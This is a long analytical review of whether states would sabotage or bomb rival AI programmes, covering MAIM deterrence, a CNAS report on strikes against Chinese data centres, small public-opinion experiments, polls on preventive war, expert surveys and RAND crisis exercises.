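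In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a serious escalation. Burdette and Demelash gave almost the opposite advice, suggesting that states spread AGI development across many protected sites to make attacks less rewarding. MAIM works only if each side's project stays vulnerable, so a government could follow both pieces of advice only to a limited extent.

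Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a description of the present. They write that it "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", though elsewhere they say only that states are approaching such a situation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats their argument as a forecast of what great powers will do. There is good evidence that states could sabotage AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that security at most AI companies is lax, that the chip supply chain is fragile, and that the largest data centres produce too much heat to be easily built underground. They add that cyber commands already prepare attacks on rivals' technology as part of their job. But deterrence exists only if somebody holds back for fear of the consequences, and companies are still openly building ever larger data centres, which suggests that fear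 of sabotage does not yet restrain them.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that nuclear powers don't attack one another because the victim would have enough weapons left to destroy the attacker. MAD is a threat to retaliate after an attack, so it has failed if anyone has to carry it out.

Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it was finished, even if the rival had not attacked anyone. The aim is to deny the rival what it hoped to gain. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A state could sabotage a project several times and still count the policy a success. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest using early, milder attacks as messages when other ways of communicating have failed. MAIM's proposers hope that nobody will need to bomb a data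 centre, but they expect that states may well use the milder methods.

This difference lets Hendrycks and Khoja answer some objections easily. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that MAIM would lack MAD's reliable retaliation, and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither matters much, because sabotage that stops the project has worked whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur.

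### Would the threat deter anyone?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of RAND, as arguing that even a credible threat might not deter a rival, because the rival would lose its programme whether it stopped work or suffered sabotage. Abecassis similarly argued that an attack would not harm a determined rival enough to stop it from racing.

Suppose, for example, that a government values superintelligence at 100 and that trying to build it costs 10. If the government gives up now, it gets nothing and spends nothing. If successful sabotage would only wreck the project, the government should still try unless the chance of sabotage succeeding is above 90%. If successful sabotage would also do 50 worth of damage to the country, as bombing and the fighting that followed might, the government should give up once that chance is above 60%.

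Bombing looks like the better deterrent in this example, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power is harder to believe than a threat of quiet cyberattacks, which a state could suffer and still carry on with its programme. MAIM therefore has to rely on threats that are either mild or hard to believe, at least until a rival is so alarmed that it would accept a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If protection raised the cost of the project from 10 to 30, a 70% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter the state in the first version of the example, though better protection would presumably also make sabotage less likely to work. Threats could also steer the state towards safer methods if rivals reserved their worst attacks for the riskiest ones. A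 state that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race whatever the consequences if it expected such a response.

This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a rival and learn about its aims, but it is less reassuring about the risk of war. If a state continues its AI programme despite several attacks, its rivals must either attack more severely or accept that their threats have failed.

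### Where would the line be?

A state needs some idea of where a line is to avoid crossing it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at the point where AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, rather than helping human researchers. Their proposal would still permit the research agents whose results OpenAI published in November, since people remain central to that work. But AI's share of the research could grow gradually, with no clear point at which the human share stopped mattering, and a foreign government would struggle to observe the change.

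Abecassis objected that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that states could draw the line earlier if necessary. They also say the line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

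The comparison with the power grid isn't very close. Governments don't routinely attack foreign power grids, so they can stay well within a vague limit. AI companies do AI research every day and make money from each improvement. To stay well within a vague limit, they would have to give up work that nobody meant to forbid.

Rehman and colleagues also warned that poor intelligence could lead to attacks on projects that were nowhere near superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the race, arguing that frightened governments would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had written about MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They are right that the race creates the temptation to attack, and inspections and agreed lines could reduce it.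 But a policy of preparing attacks and leaving one's own sites exposed may add to that temptation if inspections never begin.

Under MAIM, states would threaten one another with sabotage before any agreement existed. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, and that these will eventually support enforceable agreements. MIRI's plan would have states agree first and threaten force to protect the agreement.

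### Stokes's report and the headlines about it

In *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published on August 27, 2026, Stokes recommends better ways to track progress towards AGI and talks with China that cover AGI. Stokes proposes neither a ban nor a public threat. The executive summary does not mention bombing, and the recommendation closest to it is a scenario exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project.

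In the body of the report, Stokes more bluntly asks the government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes in case a surprise breakthrough brings China to AGI first, or close to it. An attack might target the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, either before or after China had finished it. Planners would have to choose the sites and weapons and weigh the risk of a general war. Stokes notes that bombing would cross a line that the two countries have never crossed. A French article on Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

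At an online event on September 3, Stokes went a little further, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This is a step towards preparing an attack, since officials would know what evidence to collect. It could also restrain a president, because a standard of proof the government had already agreed on would make it harder to order a strike on a rumour. The Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 (SET News, 2026) reported that Stokes had called on the United States to start preparing for "extreme measures", including strikes. That is a fair summary if "preparing" means planning, but readers could easily take it to mean more.

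Some headlines left out the planning. Wilkins's headline kept the word "consider", but that of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented the idea as an instruction from Stokes. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, described the report as suggesting strikes and added that critics widely considered the recommendation reckless. The headline on the Chinese news site 中华网 (China.com, 2026) said an American think tank had proposed military strikes, while the page's description said only that the report openly discussed them.

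William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, said that striking Chinese data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". Stokes had not recommended a strike, but an exercise of this kind makes sense only if a strike might sometimes be the right choice, and Hartung's objection applies to that assumption too. Chinese officials would also find it hard to ignore a former White House official publicly discussing how to choose targets in their country, even though Stokes no longer speaks for the American government.

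## How many members of the public would support a strike, and what changes their minds?

No large poll seems to have asked people whether they would support a military strike on a rival's AI programme. The closest evidence comes from three small experiments by one researcher, who recruited about 120 people in total. Probably only about 40 of them had to decide whether to order a strike. Political scientists have run much larger experiments on attacks against nuclear programmes and other targets, and pollsters have asked about real attacks on Iran. This work shows what people's answers tend to depend on, but none of it measures support for bombing a data centre.

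### The experiments about AI

The researcher wanted to know whether talking about an AI crisis makes conflict more likely or encourages people to cooperate before a crisis happens. The 42 participants in the first experiment came from a Telegram channel for an online community with a strong interest in AI risk. About half read a vignette, a short scenario in which they were the president of the United States and heard that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly. China intended to give the system control of its armed forces and much else within days or weeks. The president's advisers recommended an immediate strike with every available weapon. Of those who read the vignette, 38% authorised the strike.

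In a later experiment with 40 people in the United States, participants again had to decide, as president, whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. This time 90% of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20% of liberals.

These percentages are less precise than they look. If 21 people read the first vignette, 38% means eight of them said yes. If half of the later participants read the scenario, and half of those were conservatives, the other two figures come from only ten people each. A 95% confidence interval gives a rough idea of how much chance alone could have affected such results. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure for the wider group.

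| Who decided | Likely count | Share authorising a strike | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 8 of 21 | 38% | 21–59% |
| Later experiment, conservatives | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| Later experiment, liberals | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |

The first result therefore fits either a small minority or a clear majority in favour. The political gap in the later experiment is probably real, at least among people like the participants. If conservatives and liberals actually agreed, a gap this large between two groups of ten would appear by chance only about once in 180 experiments. But the true gap could be from about 27 to 86 percentage points.

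The intervals also assume that the participants were a random sample of some wider group. They weren't, so 38% is not an estimate of what the American public thinks. People who follow a channel about AI risk have probably read a lot about superintelligence. This might make them more willing to strike, because they take the danger seriously, or less willing, because they have also thought about nuclear war.

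### Effects on attitudes to cooperation

Everyone in the first experiment also estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in each of four ways over the next 100 years. People who had read the vignette gave higher estimates, on average, for all four. Their average for an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons was 48%, compared with 39% among those who had not. The averages were 28% and 23% for mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres, 19% and 13% for a robust joint pause in AI development, and 20% and 13% for moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project.

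If the vignette had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time on the researcher's combined test. That is weak evidence from such a small group, but it is surprising that people who had just considered bombing China thought cooperation more likely. Perhaps imagining the crisis made them think governments would work harder to avoid it.

The two later experiments, with 39 and 40 people, did not repeat this result, as neither produced a significant change in attitudes to international cooperation. In one, participants answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, until most concluded that they would trust nobody. They did not consider a strike. In the other, participants faced the crisis with China.

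The first experiment, though, measured what people expected governments to do, while the later two measured what people wanted. Support for cooperation also started so high that it had little room to grow. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that no country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was above 6. Agreement that a joint international project would be better than a race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1. With about 20 people in each group, the researcher could have reliably detected only a very large change.

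Conservatives and liberals held similar views on cooperation but disagreed sharply about the strike. Many people may therefore want an international project and still be willing to bomb China if they think it is too late to set one up. But one reader objected that people would probably oppose a single country having sole control of almost anything. Agreeing that no country should have sole control is also much easier than accepting foreign inspectors in American data centres.

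### How the vignette encourages a yes

The first vignette leaves out most of what makes the real decision difficult. The advisers are unanimous, so a participant who refuses has to overrule the entire national security team. Better intelligence won't arrive in time, so there is no point in waiting. China has been deliberately hiding its position and delaying an international response, which makes talking to it look useless. The participant can only authorise the strike or refuse, and can't call Beijing, order a cyberattack, or threaten to strike unless China lets inspectors in by the end of the week.

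The vignette also leaves out how many people the strike would kill, whether it would work, and how China might respond. Participants presumably know that China has nuclear weapons, but they may not think about them unless reminded. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people don't take deaths into account unless a researcher prompts them to.

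Some of the wording could instead lower support. A strike with "all available capabilities" sounds like a nuclear attack, so some participants who would have accepted a raid on a few buildings may have rejected it. The advisers also call the threat only "plausible". On balance, the vignette probably raises support, because its advisers all agree, whereas a real president would hear from at least one who disagreed.

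Critics found a similar fault in a much larger survey about attacking North Korea. Respondents read that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military officers, recommended no particular course but warned that an attack would probably become less effective with time. That is more neutral than unanimous advice to strike, but 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019), a commentary on a website that specialises in that country, objects that respondents learned little about diplomacy or America's ability to deter an attack. Some may have assumed that war was coming anyway. One supporter of the strike described the choice as one between a 10% chance of retaliation after a strike and a "100 percent chance" without one. Support from someone who believes that reflects a belief about North Korea more than a willingness to start a war.

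This problem is worse with AI, because most people have much firmer ideas about what a nuclear missile does than about recursive self-improvement. If they read in a vignette that a Chinese system is about to become unstoppable, they have little knowledge to question it with.

### Support for attacking before a threat materialises

Americans divide almost evenly on whether striking first can be right in principle. In October 2017, when relations with North Korea were especially hostile, Pew Research Center (2017) asked how often force is justified against countries that may seriously threaten the United States but have not attacked it. Twelve percent said often, 38% sometimes, 28% rarely and 20% never. Pew called this "pre-emptive" force, but the question did not mention an imminent attack, so it also covered preventive strikes.

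The Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), a poll of 1,254 adults in May and June, included a similar choice. Of those polled, 46% said the United States is better off acting decisively before threats grow, while 49% preferred restraint because decisive action can create bigger problems later. The two questions are too different to show whether opinion has changed since 2017, but neither side had a clear majority in either poll.

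Support was somewhat lower for a specific attack on a country with nuclear weapons. Haworth, Sagan and Valentino surveyed 3,000 Americans for *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (2019). According to The National Interest's *Poll*, just over a third supported a preventive attack if North Korea resumed testing long-range missiles that could reach the United States. A third supported using nuclear weapons first, however many civilians that would kill.

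That last result is hard to explain if people were carefully weighing the harm a strike would do. Haworth and colleagues varied the scenario between groups, changing the weapons (conventional or nuclear) and the chance of success. The expected civilian casualties in North and South Korea ranged from 15,000 to 1.5 million, according to Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. If a third of people choose a nuclear strike at either end of that range, they have probably decided that the threat must be removed and are paying little attention to the casualties.

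### Deaths, weapons and the chance of success

But deaths mattered more than any other factor in the experiment by Allison and colleagues. In January 2023 they recruited 1,046 American adults through an online panel and described a war in which Japan, an American ally, was fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea. The United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian factory that made weapons for warships. A large industrial building in China resembles a data centre about as closely as any of the targets in these experiments.

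Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes, rated every strike from strong disapproval to strong approval, and chose one from each pair. Four features varied at random: the country, the weapon, whether the chance of success was 65% or 95%, and whether the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can work out how much each one affects people's choices while the others stay the same.

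The number of deaths had the largest effect on support, and a better chance of success raised it. But people cared about the type of weapon even when deaths and the chance of success were equal. They preferred cyberattacks, then conventional strikes, then cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons came last, in that order. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike that was likely to work and a non-nuclear one that was less likely to, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time.

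In a 2013 experiment, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave respondents a scenario in which the terrorist group al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. Only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. Allison and colleagues note that respondents objected to nuclear weapons mainly because using them might encourage other countries to use them against the United States.

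How researchers present the options may explain much of the disagreement. In the North Korea survey, each person saw one version of an attack and had nothing to compare it with. In the conjoint experiment, people saw strikes side by side, which made it obvious that one would kill many more people than another. Allison and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate nuclear weapons less when they see them in a longer list of weapons. They also used words such as "many" instead of exact figures, because large numbers can numb people to what they mean.

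This suggests that many people who would approve a strike on an AI programme when it is the only option would choose something milder if they could. A cyberattack that corrupted a training run would probably be more popular than bombing, even if people thought both would work equally well. Escalation in MAIM would follow roughly this order, with states trying quiet sabotage before physical attacks.

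However, the conjoint experiment is seriously limited as evidence about an unprovoked strike. Respondents had to choose one strike from each pair and couldn't reject both, so their choices show which attack they preferred, but not whether they wanted one. The separate approval ratings are more informative. On average, people neither approved nor disapproved of conventional strikes and cyberattacks. Those attacks were meant to help an ally in a war that had already started, and a strike on a data centre in peacetime might well be less popular.

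### The target and the alternatives

Support also depends on which country would be attacked. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked people in the United States and Britain whether their government should attack the nuclear sites of a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others read that it was not, but the descriptions were otherwise the same. Support was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain and about 11 points lower in the United States when the country was a democracy. People thought a democracy was less threatening and that attacking it was less moral. They did not expect the attack to do much more harm to their own country or to be much more likely to fail.

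Johns and Davies compared the American and British publics in 2012 and also found that people were somewhat more willing to attack dictatorships than democracies. Respondents were more willing to attack Islamic countries than Christian ones too, so they were not simply judging how dangerous a government was. Some political scientists now argue that racial prejudice explains part of the apparent preference for peace with democracies, though others dispute this.

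On this evidence, Americans would probably accept a strike on a Chinese AI programme more readily than the same strike on a British one. This difference makes sense if they fear domination by a foreign government, but much less sense if they fear that engineers will lose control of the system. No experiment seems to have tested whether people distinguish between these two dangers.

China's nuclear weapons probably reduce support for a strike. Allison and colleagues note that researchers have found less support for American nuclear strikes in scenarios where the enemy also has nuclear weapons. In Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, Sagan said he would not apply his earlier findings on Iran directly to North Korea, which could retaliate against South Korea, Japan and the American troops stationed in the region. China could do far more damage than North Korea, so applying results about Iran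 or North Korea to China requires even more caution.

The Iran study, which Sagan and Valentino published in 2017, is nevertheless useful because it offered some respondents an alternative to invasion or nuclear attack. The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, describes the scenario as a war that begins when Iran responds to new Western sanctions. The United States could continue the war with an invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or it could drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians in the hope of forcing a surrender. A little over half of respondents preferred the bomb. Most also said they would approve of the bombing if it killed 2 million.

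In another version, the United States could end the war through a settlement that left Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, as a spiritual leader without political power. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, reported that more than 40% still preferred a bombing that would kill 100,000 Iranians. Offering the settlement lowered support for the bombing by perhaps 15 percentage points, much less than one might hope. The article interpreted the result as a sign of a desire for vengeance. Iran had attacked first in this scenario, whereas a rival that is only training an AI model has given people nothing to avenge, so an alternative might persuade more of them.

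Approval from other countries could also affect support. When researchers asked people in Brazil and China about using force, UN authorisation affected their answers much more than whether the target was a democracy. Allison and colleagues also cite studies in which mentioning the law may have changed support for a strike. Duck of Minerva criticised the North Korea survey partly because the attack it described would violate the UN Charter. Someone who supports a strike in the first AI vignette might support it less after learning that it was illegal, or more if it enforced a treaty that China had signed.

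### What polls about Iran add

Polls about Iran are useful because people were thinking about a real country and, by 2026, a real war. YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025) surveyed 1,126 American citizens, finishing on May 2, about seven weeks before American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. If negotiations to limit the nuclear programme failed, 41% would support military action, 37% would oppose it and 22% were not sure. The 41% is fairly close to the 38% in the first AI experiment, but the similarity means little because the AI figure could easily be wrong by 20 points.

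Support for military action was 70% among Republicans, 31% among independents and 25% among Democrats. The small AI experiment found a similar partisan gap, which this result makes easier to believe. But it doesn't show that conservatives are always keener on preventive strikes. A Republican was president, so some people's answers may have reflected whether they trusted Donald Trump. Participants in the AI experiment imagined being president themselves, which should have reduced this effect but may not have removed it.

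Polls taken after the United States went to war with Iran in 2026 seem to conflict. AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran* reports that most Americans thought the attacks had gone too far. About a third supported airstrikes on military targets or strikes to kill Iranian leaders, and 62% opposed sending ground troops. But in the Reagan Institute poll, 54% approved of that year's military actions against Iran and 45% disapproved.

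The polls took place at different times, and people can approve of a war in general and still think it went too far. The answer options probably also made a difference. AP-NORC's respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed an action, and many did. In the Reagan Institute poll, only 2% gave no opinion. Without a middle option, people with no firm view have to pick a side, and some will say yes. The AI vignette had no middle option either.

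Even supporters of the war did not necessarily want a long one. The Reagan Institute asked half its sample about American goals in Iran, and 64% said it was extremely or very important to end the conflict quickly, even if the United States did not fully achieve those goals. When asked for their preferred outcome, 39% chose a negotiated settlement with verifiable limits on Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and 36% chose regime change. A president who bombed a data centre because a poll favoured it might find that people who approved of the strike did not support the conflict that followed.

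Leaders may care about such figures even in a crisis too short for a new poll. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which public opinion data changed politicians' views on foreign policy and public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force. Polls taken years before a crisis could therefore affect which plans officials prepare, and biased polls could do some harm.

### Rivalry and military AI

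People are more willing to accept military AI when a rival is developing it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48% of Americans in a Gallup survey opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but that opinion shifted if respondents thought another country was working on them. In a much earlier Brookings survey of adult internet users, support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were already doing so, and opposition fell from 39% to 25%. Gallup also found that four in ten Americans thought an AI-enabled attack by a foreign government was very likely within two decades, and another 44% somewhat likely.

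*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. Support for military AI was higher among people who saw AI as beneficial, and among those with more hawkish views on the use of force. It was also higher among people who saw AI as risky, although the researchers had expected it to be lower. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own country to have it before an enemy does.

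Neither survey included a question about attacking China, so they don't show that warning people about AI will make them want to do so. Someone could support building their own country's system because it would make bombing the rival's unnecessary. Jungherr and colleagues also measured which attitudes go together, not what happens when someone becomes more worried. The first AI experiment, which was small, came closer to testing that, and its participants became more hopeful about cooperation.

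In the Reagan Institute poll, 75% of respondents were concerned that China might develop more advanced AI than the United States, including 45% who were extremely concerned. But 48% of respondents would support a trade deal that eased restrictions on selling China advanced American technology with possible military uses, in return for rare earth minerals and larger purchases of American farm products. Slightly fewer, 44%, would oppose it. Many respondents probably worry about China's AI in much the same way as they worry about its economy.

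In a June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI. This 20-point gap is much smaller than the one over attacking Iran. The parties may disagree more about using force than about AI itself, but the questions are too different to be sure.

### A survey that could answer the question

Measuring public support requires a large random sample. With about 1,100 people, the margin of error on a simple percentage is about three points either way. Pollsters should first ask a short, neutral question, without a dramatic story, to find out what people think before anyone tries to persuade them. Respondents should be able to say they don't know, and because the question is so unfamiliar, the share who say so would be one of the most important results.

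To find out what changes people's minds, researchers would then have to vary the story. One group might read that the president's advisers agree and another that they are divided. The stories could also vary in the expected number of deaths, the chance that the strike would work, the risk of nuclear retaliation, and whether China had rejected an offer of mutual inspections. Five features with two versions each make 32 different stories. With 3,000 respondents, fewer than 100 people would read each story, but half the sample would read that the advisers agreed and half that they were divided, which is usually enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points in support. Detecting a difference of the same size between a feature's effect on Republicans and its effect on Democrats would take about four times as many people.

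Some of the variations should separate motives that a single question mixes together. One version could describe a Chinese government that intends to use superintelligence to dominate other countries, and another could describe engineers who are about to lose control of their system. In some versions the United States would stop its own AI programme at the same time. If people support bombing China to prevent a loss of control, but not when the United States would have to stop too, they are probably more concerned about winning than about losing control. Researchers could also vary the president's party, and describe the attack as "pre-emptive" to only half of the respondents to see how much the word matters.

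Respondents should have more options than attacking or doing nothing. They could rank talks, sanctions, secret sabotage, a cyberattack, conventional bombing and waiting for more evidence, and separately say which they would accept if the president chose it. Many people might accept a strike that they wouldn't choose themselves, and a president would want to know both numbers. Those who chose a strike should then hear that China had retaliated against an American city or military base, and say whether they still thought the strike was right.

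Researchers should also ask people in China whether they would support an attack on American data centres. Americans who think it reasonable to bomb a data centre in China might learn something from the results.

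## What do surveys and exercises show about experts?

A president deciding whether to bomb a rival's AI programme would probably rely on a few dozen officials and advisers. No researchers seem to have surveyed such people on whether they would support an attack. In two surveys from 2026, experts said how they expect AI to affect relations between the great powers. Researchers have also run exercises in which officials and specialists recommended responses to imaginary AI crises.

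Neither the surveys nor the exercises show how many experts would want a strike. An official might expect the United States and China to fight over AI one day and therefore oppose anything that could start a war. The same official might choose a strike in an exercise because the other options in the scenario look hopeless, but advise against one in a real crisis. Some experts do publicly recommend preparing for strikes, as Stokes did in the report that Wilkins covered, but that doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

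### What national security practitioners expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people in the United States, carried out between April 30 and July 15 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these people, 87% worked or had worked for the American government, typically for about ten years. They included retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president. Many are the kind of people a president might consult about a strike.

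Of the respondents, 54% said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% said it would reduce the risk, and 27% were uncertain. The remaining 12% chose "other", mostly because they thought the effect would depend on factors such as how the two countries used AI and which of them was ahead.

The 54% figure doesn't show how many respondents expect a war. Someone who thinks AI will raise the yearly chance of war from 1% to 1.5% would give the same answer as someone who thinks war is almost certain, and escalation could also mean a cyberattack or a confrontation at sea. On a separate question about how AI would change conflict, the most common answer was "unsure", at 32%. Only 23% chose new conflict between great powers, while 19% chose more frequent regional conflicts and 15% chose no significant change.

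Neither question was about attacks on AI programmes, and a war could begin in many other ways, for example if military AI misread a radar signal and nobody had time to check. The practitioners seemed to worry a lot about this kind of danger. Their top concern about military AI, which 62% put among their three biggest, was that it would speed up operations beyond what human commanders could manage.

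The questions about "red lines" concern attacks ordered by AI, but are also easy to misread as being about attacks on AI programmes. Seventy percent said AI systems should not start military action by themselves if it could escalate a conflict between states, and 96% said only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. Someone could agree with both statements and still want a president to order the bombing of a data centre.

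### Beliefs that could affect a decision

Some of the other answers are more useful for predicting how officials might think about a strike. The practitioners' median best guess was that AGI would arrive in 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Burdette and Demelash argued that an attack becomes more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring decisive power, so it matters that people close to government now take the technology seriously. But these forecasts don't show whether the practitioners expect the first country to get AGI to dominate the others.

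The practitioners disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI. About 39% were confident that they would and 39% were sceptical, while only 5% were very confident. Officials who doubt that they will get a warning might want to act early, or they might conclude that they could never justify acting. Respondents also wrote that the government had no process for deciding what to do if there were signs that AI was escaping control. The exercise that Stokes proposed would help with the related problem of how to respond to China's progress.

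Many also took the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The survey's web summary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, wrongly says that 33% of respondents expected this to happen, but someone who puts the chance at 33% thinks it probably won't.

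Respondents' biggest worry about AI and national security was deliberate misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. It was among the top three threats for 72% of them, compared with 39% for people gradually handing over decisions to AI. Bombing a superpower's largest data centres would not obviously stop a terrorist group from misusing a model that is already available.

All these figures come from a convenience sample, which means the researchers recruited people they could reach instead of choosing them at random. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and paid $150 to each person who completed the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may contain too many people who already think AI policy is important. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called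 for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. These limitations don't justify dismissing the results, but the figure for American officials as a whole may not be 54%.

### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed a broader group between April 30 and June 16, inviting its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes around the world. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 237 of which covered every section. Of the people who gave personal details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 39% rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI, compared with 73% for international relations.

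These experts thought that putting AI into military systems made war between great powers more likely, because of risks such as loss of control over autonomous weapons, faster cyberattacks, and rushed decisions that lead to mistakes. This broadly agrees with the practitioners' view of escalation, but again the experts did not say that one state would attack another's AI programme.

Two other questions asked directly about the effects of a US–China conflict. About 53% said it would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, and 53% said it would fragment the international rules on AI. Respondents could give these answers even if they thought a conflict very unlikely.

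The experts were divided over how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI would be spread by 2035, which is more important to the case for striking first. Answering on a slider, about 46% expected two or three actors to have this ability, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose a position near the middle. If dozens of actors could build such systems, one country would find it harder to stay permanently ahead, and destroying one programme would achieve less. But there could still be a dangerous period before 2035 in which one country has a large lead.

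Only 32% of experts aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The groups were small, with 95 and 65 people respectively, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. If the younger experts keep their views as they move into senior jobs, future governments may fear a single dominant AI power more than today's senior experts do.

More than 80% of respondents expected the world's rules on AI to be closer to fragmented than coherent in 2035. A plurality thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding global agreement. So at least some of them seem to see the two countries as both the main obstacle to a global agreement and the best hope for one, and to see some point in diplomacy.

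### Recommendations in a simulated crisis

RAND has run a series of exercises called Infinite Potential. In October 2025 Rich Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, in which participants had played for a combined total of more than 1,400 hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average run had about 13 players. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of simulations is now in the hundreds.

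*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario closely related to the choice between racing and restraint. In six runs, players acted as senior officials advising the president, and someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion. The players first heard from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had already crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI, and asked the government for help. The players discussed options from their staffs and made recommendations.

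Many recommendations were meant to help American companies. Players often wanted more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players disagreed over how to treat China. Those who thought the danger of falling behind was greater than the danger to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

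Predd and colleagues' results are consistent with the distinction between fearing domination and fearing loss of control, but the players' beliefs may not have caused their recommendations. Someone who already wanted to be tough on China might be quicker to believe that AGI would give China a lasting advantage.

"Slowing China's progress" could mean export controls, stealing secrets, a cyberattack or a missile strike. Predd and colleagues say that players' views of the advantage from AGI affected how seriously they considered options that could make a crisis less stable. But they don't mention a military strike in their summary, or give the number of players who favoured each kind of response, so it would be wrong to treat "more aggressive" as meaning "in favour of a strike".

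The players also never face the hardest decision, which would come if a Chinese system were weeks from completion and the United States had nothing like it. At the start of the story, China is only starting a programme that it hopes will reach AGI within a year, and in the second part an American company may already have AGI. The second part is closer to the situation that worried Burdette and Demelash more, in which a country that has AGI considers attacking to keep its monopoly.

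The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, and what that advantage would be. They also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were believable. In the worked example of a declining state, the choice between waiting and attacking depends on roughly these unknowns. The exercise doesn't resolve them, but it suggests that officials would urgently want answers and might not have them.

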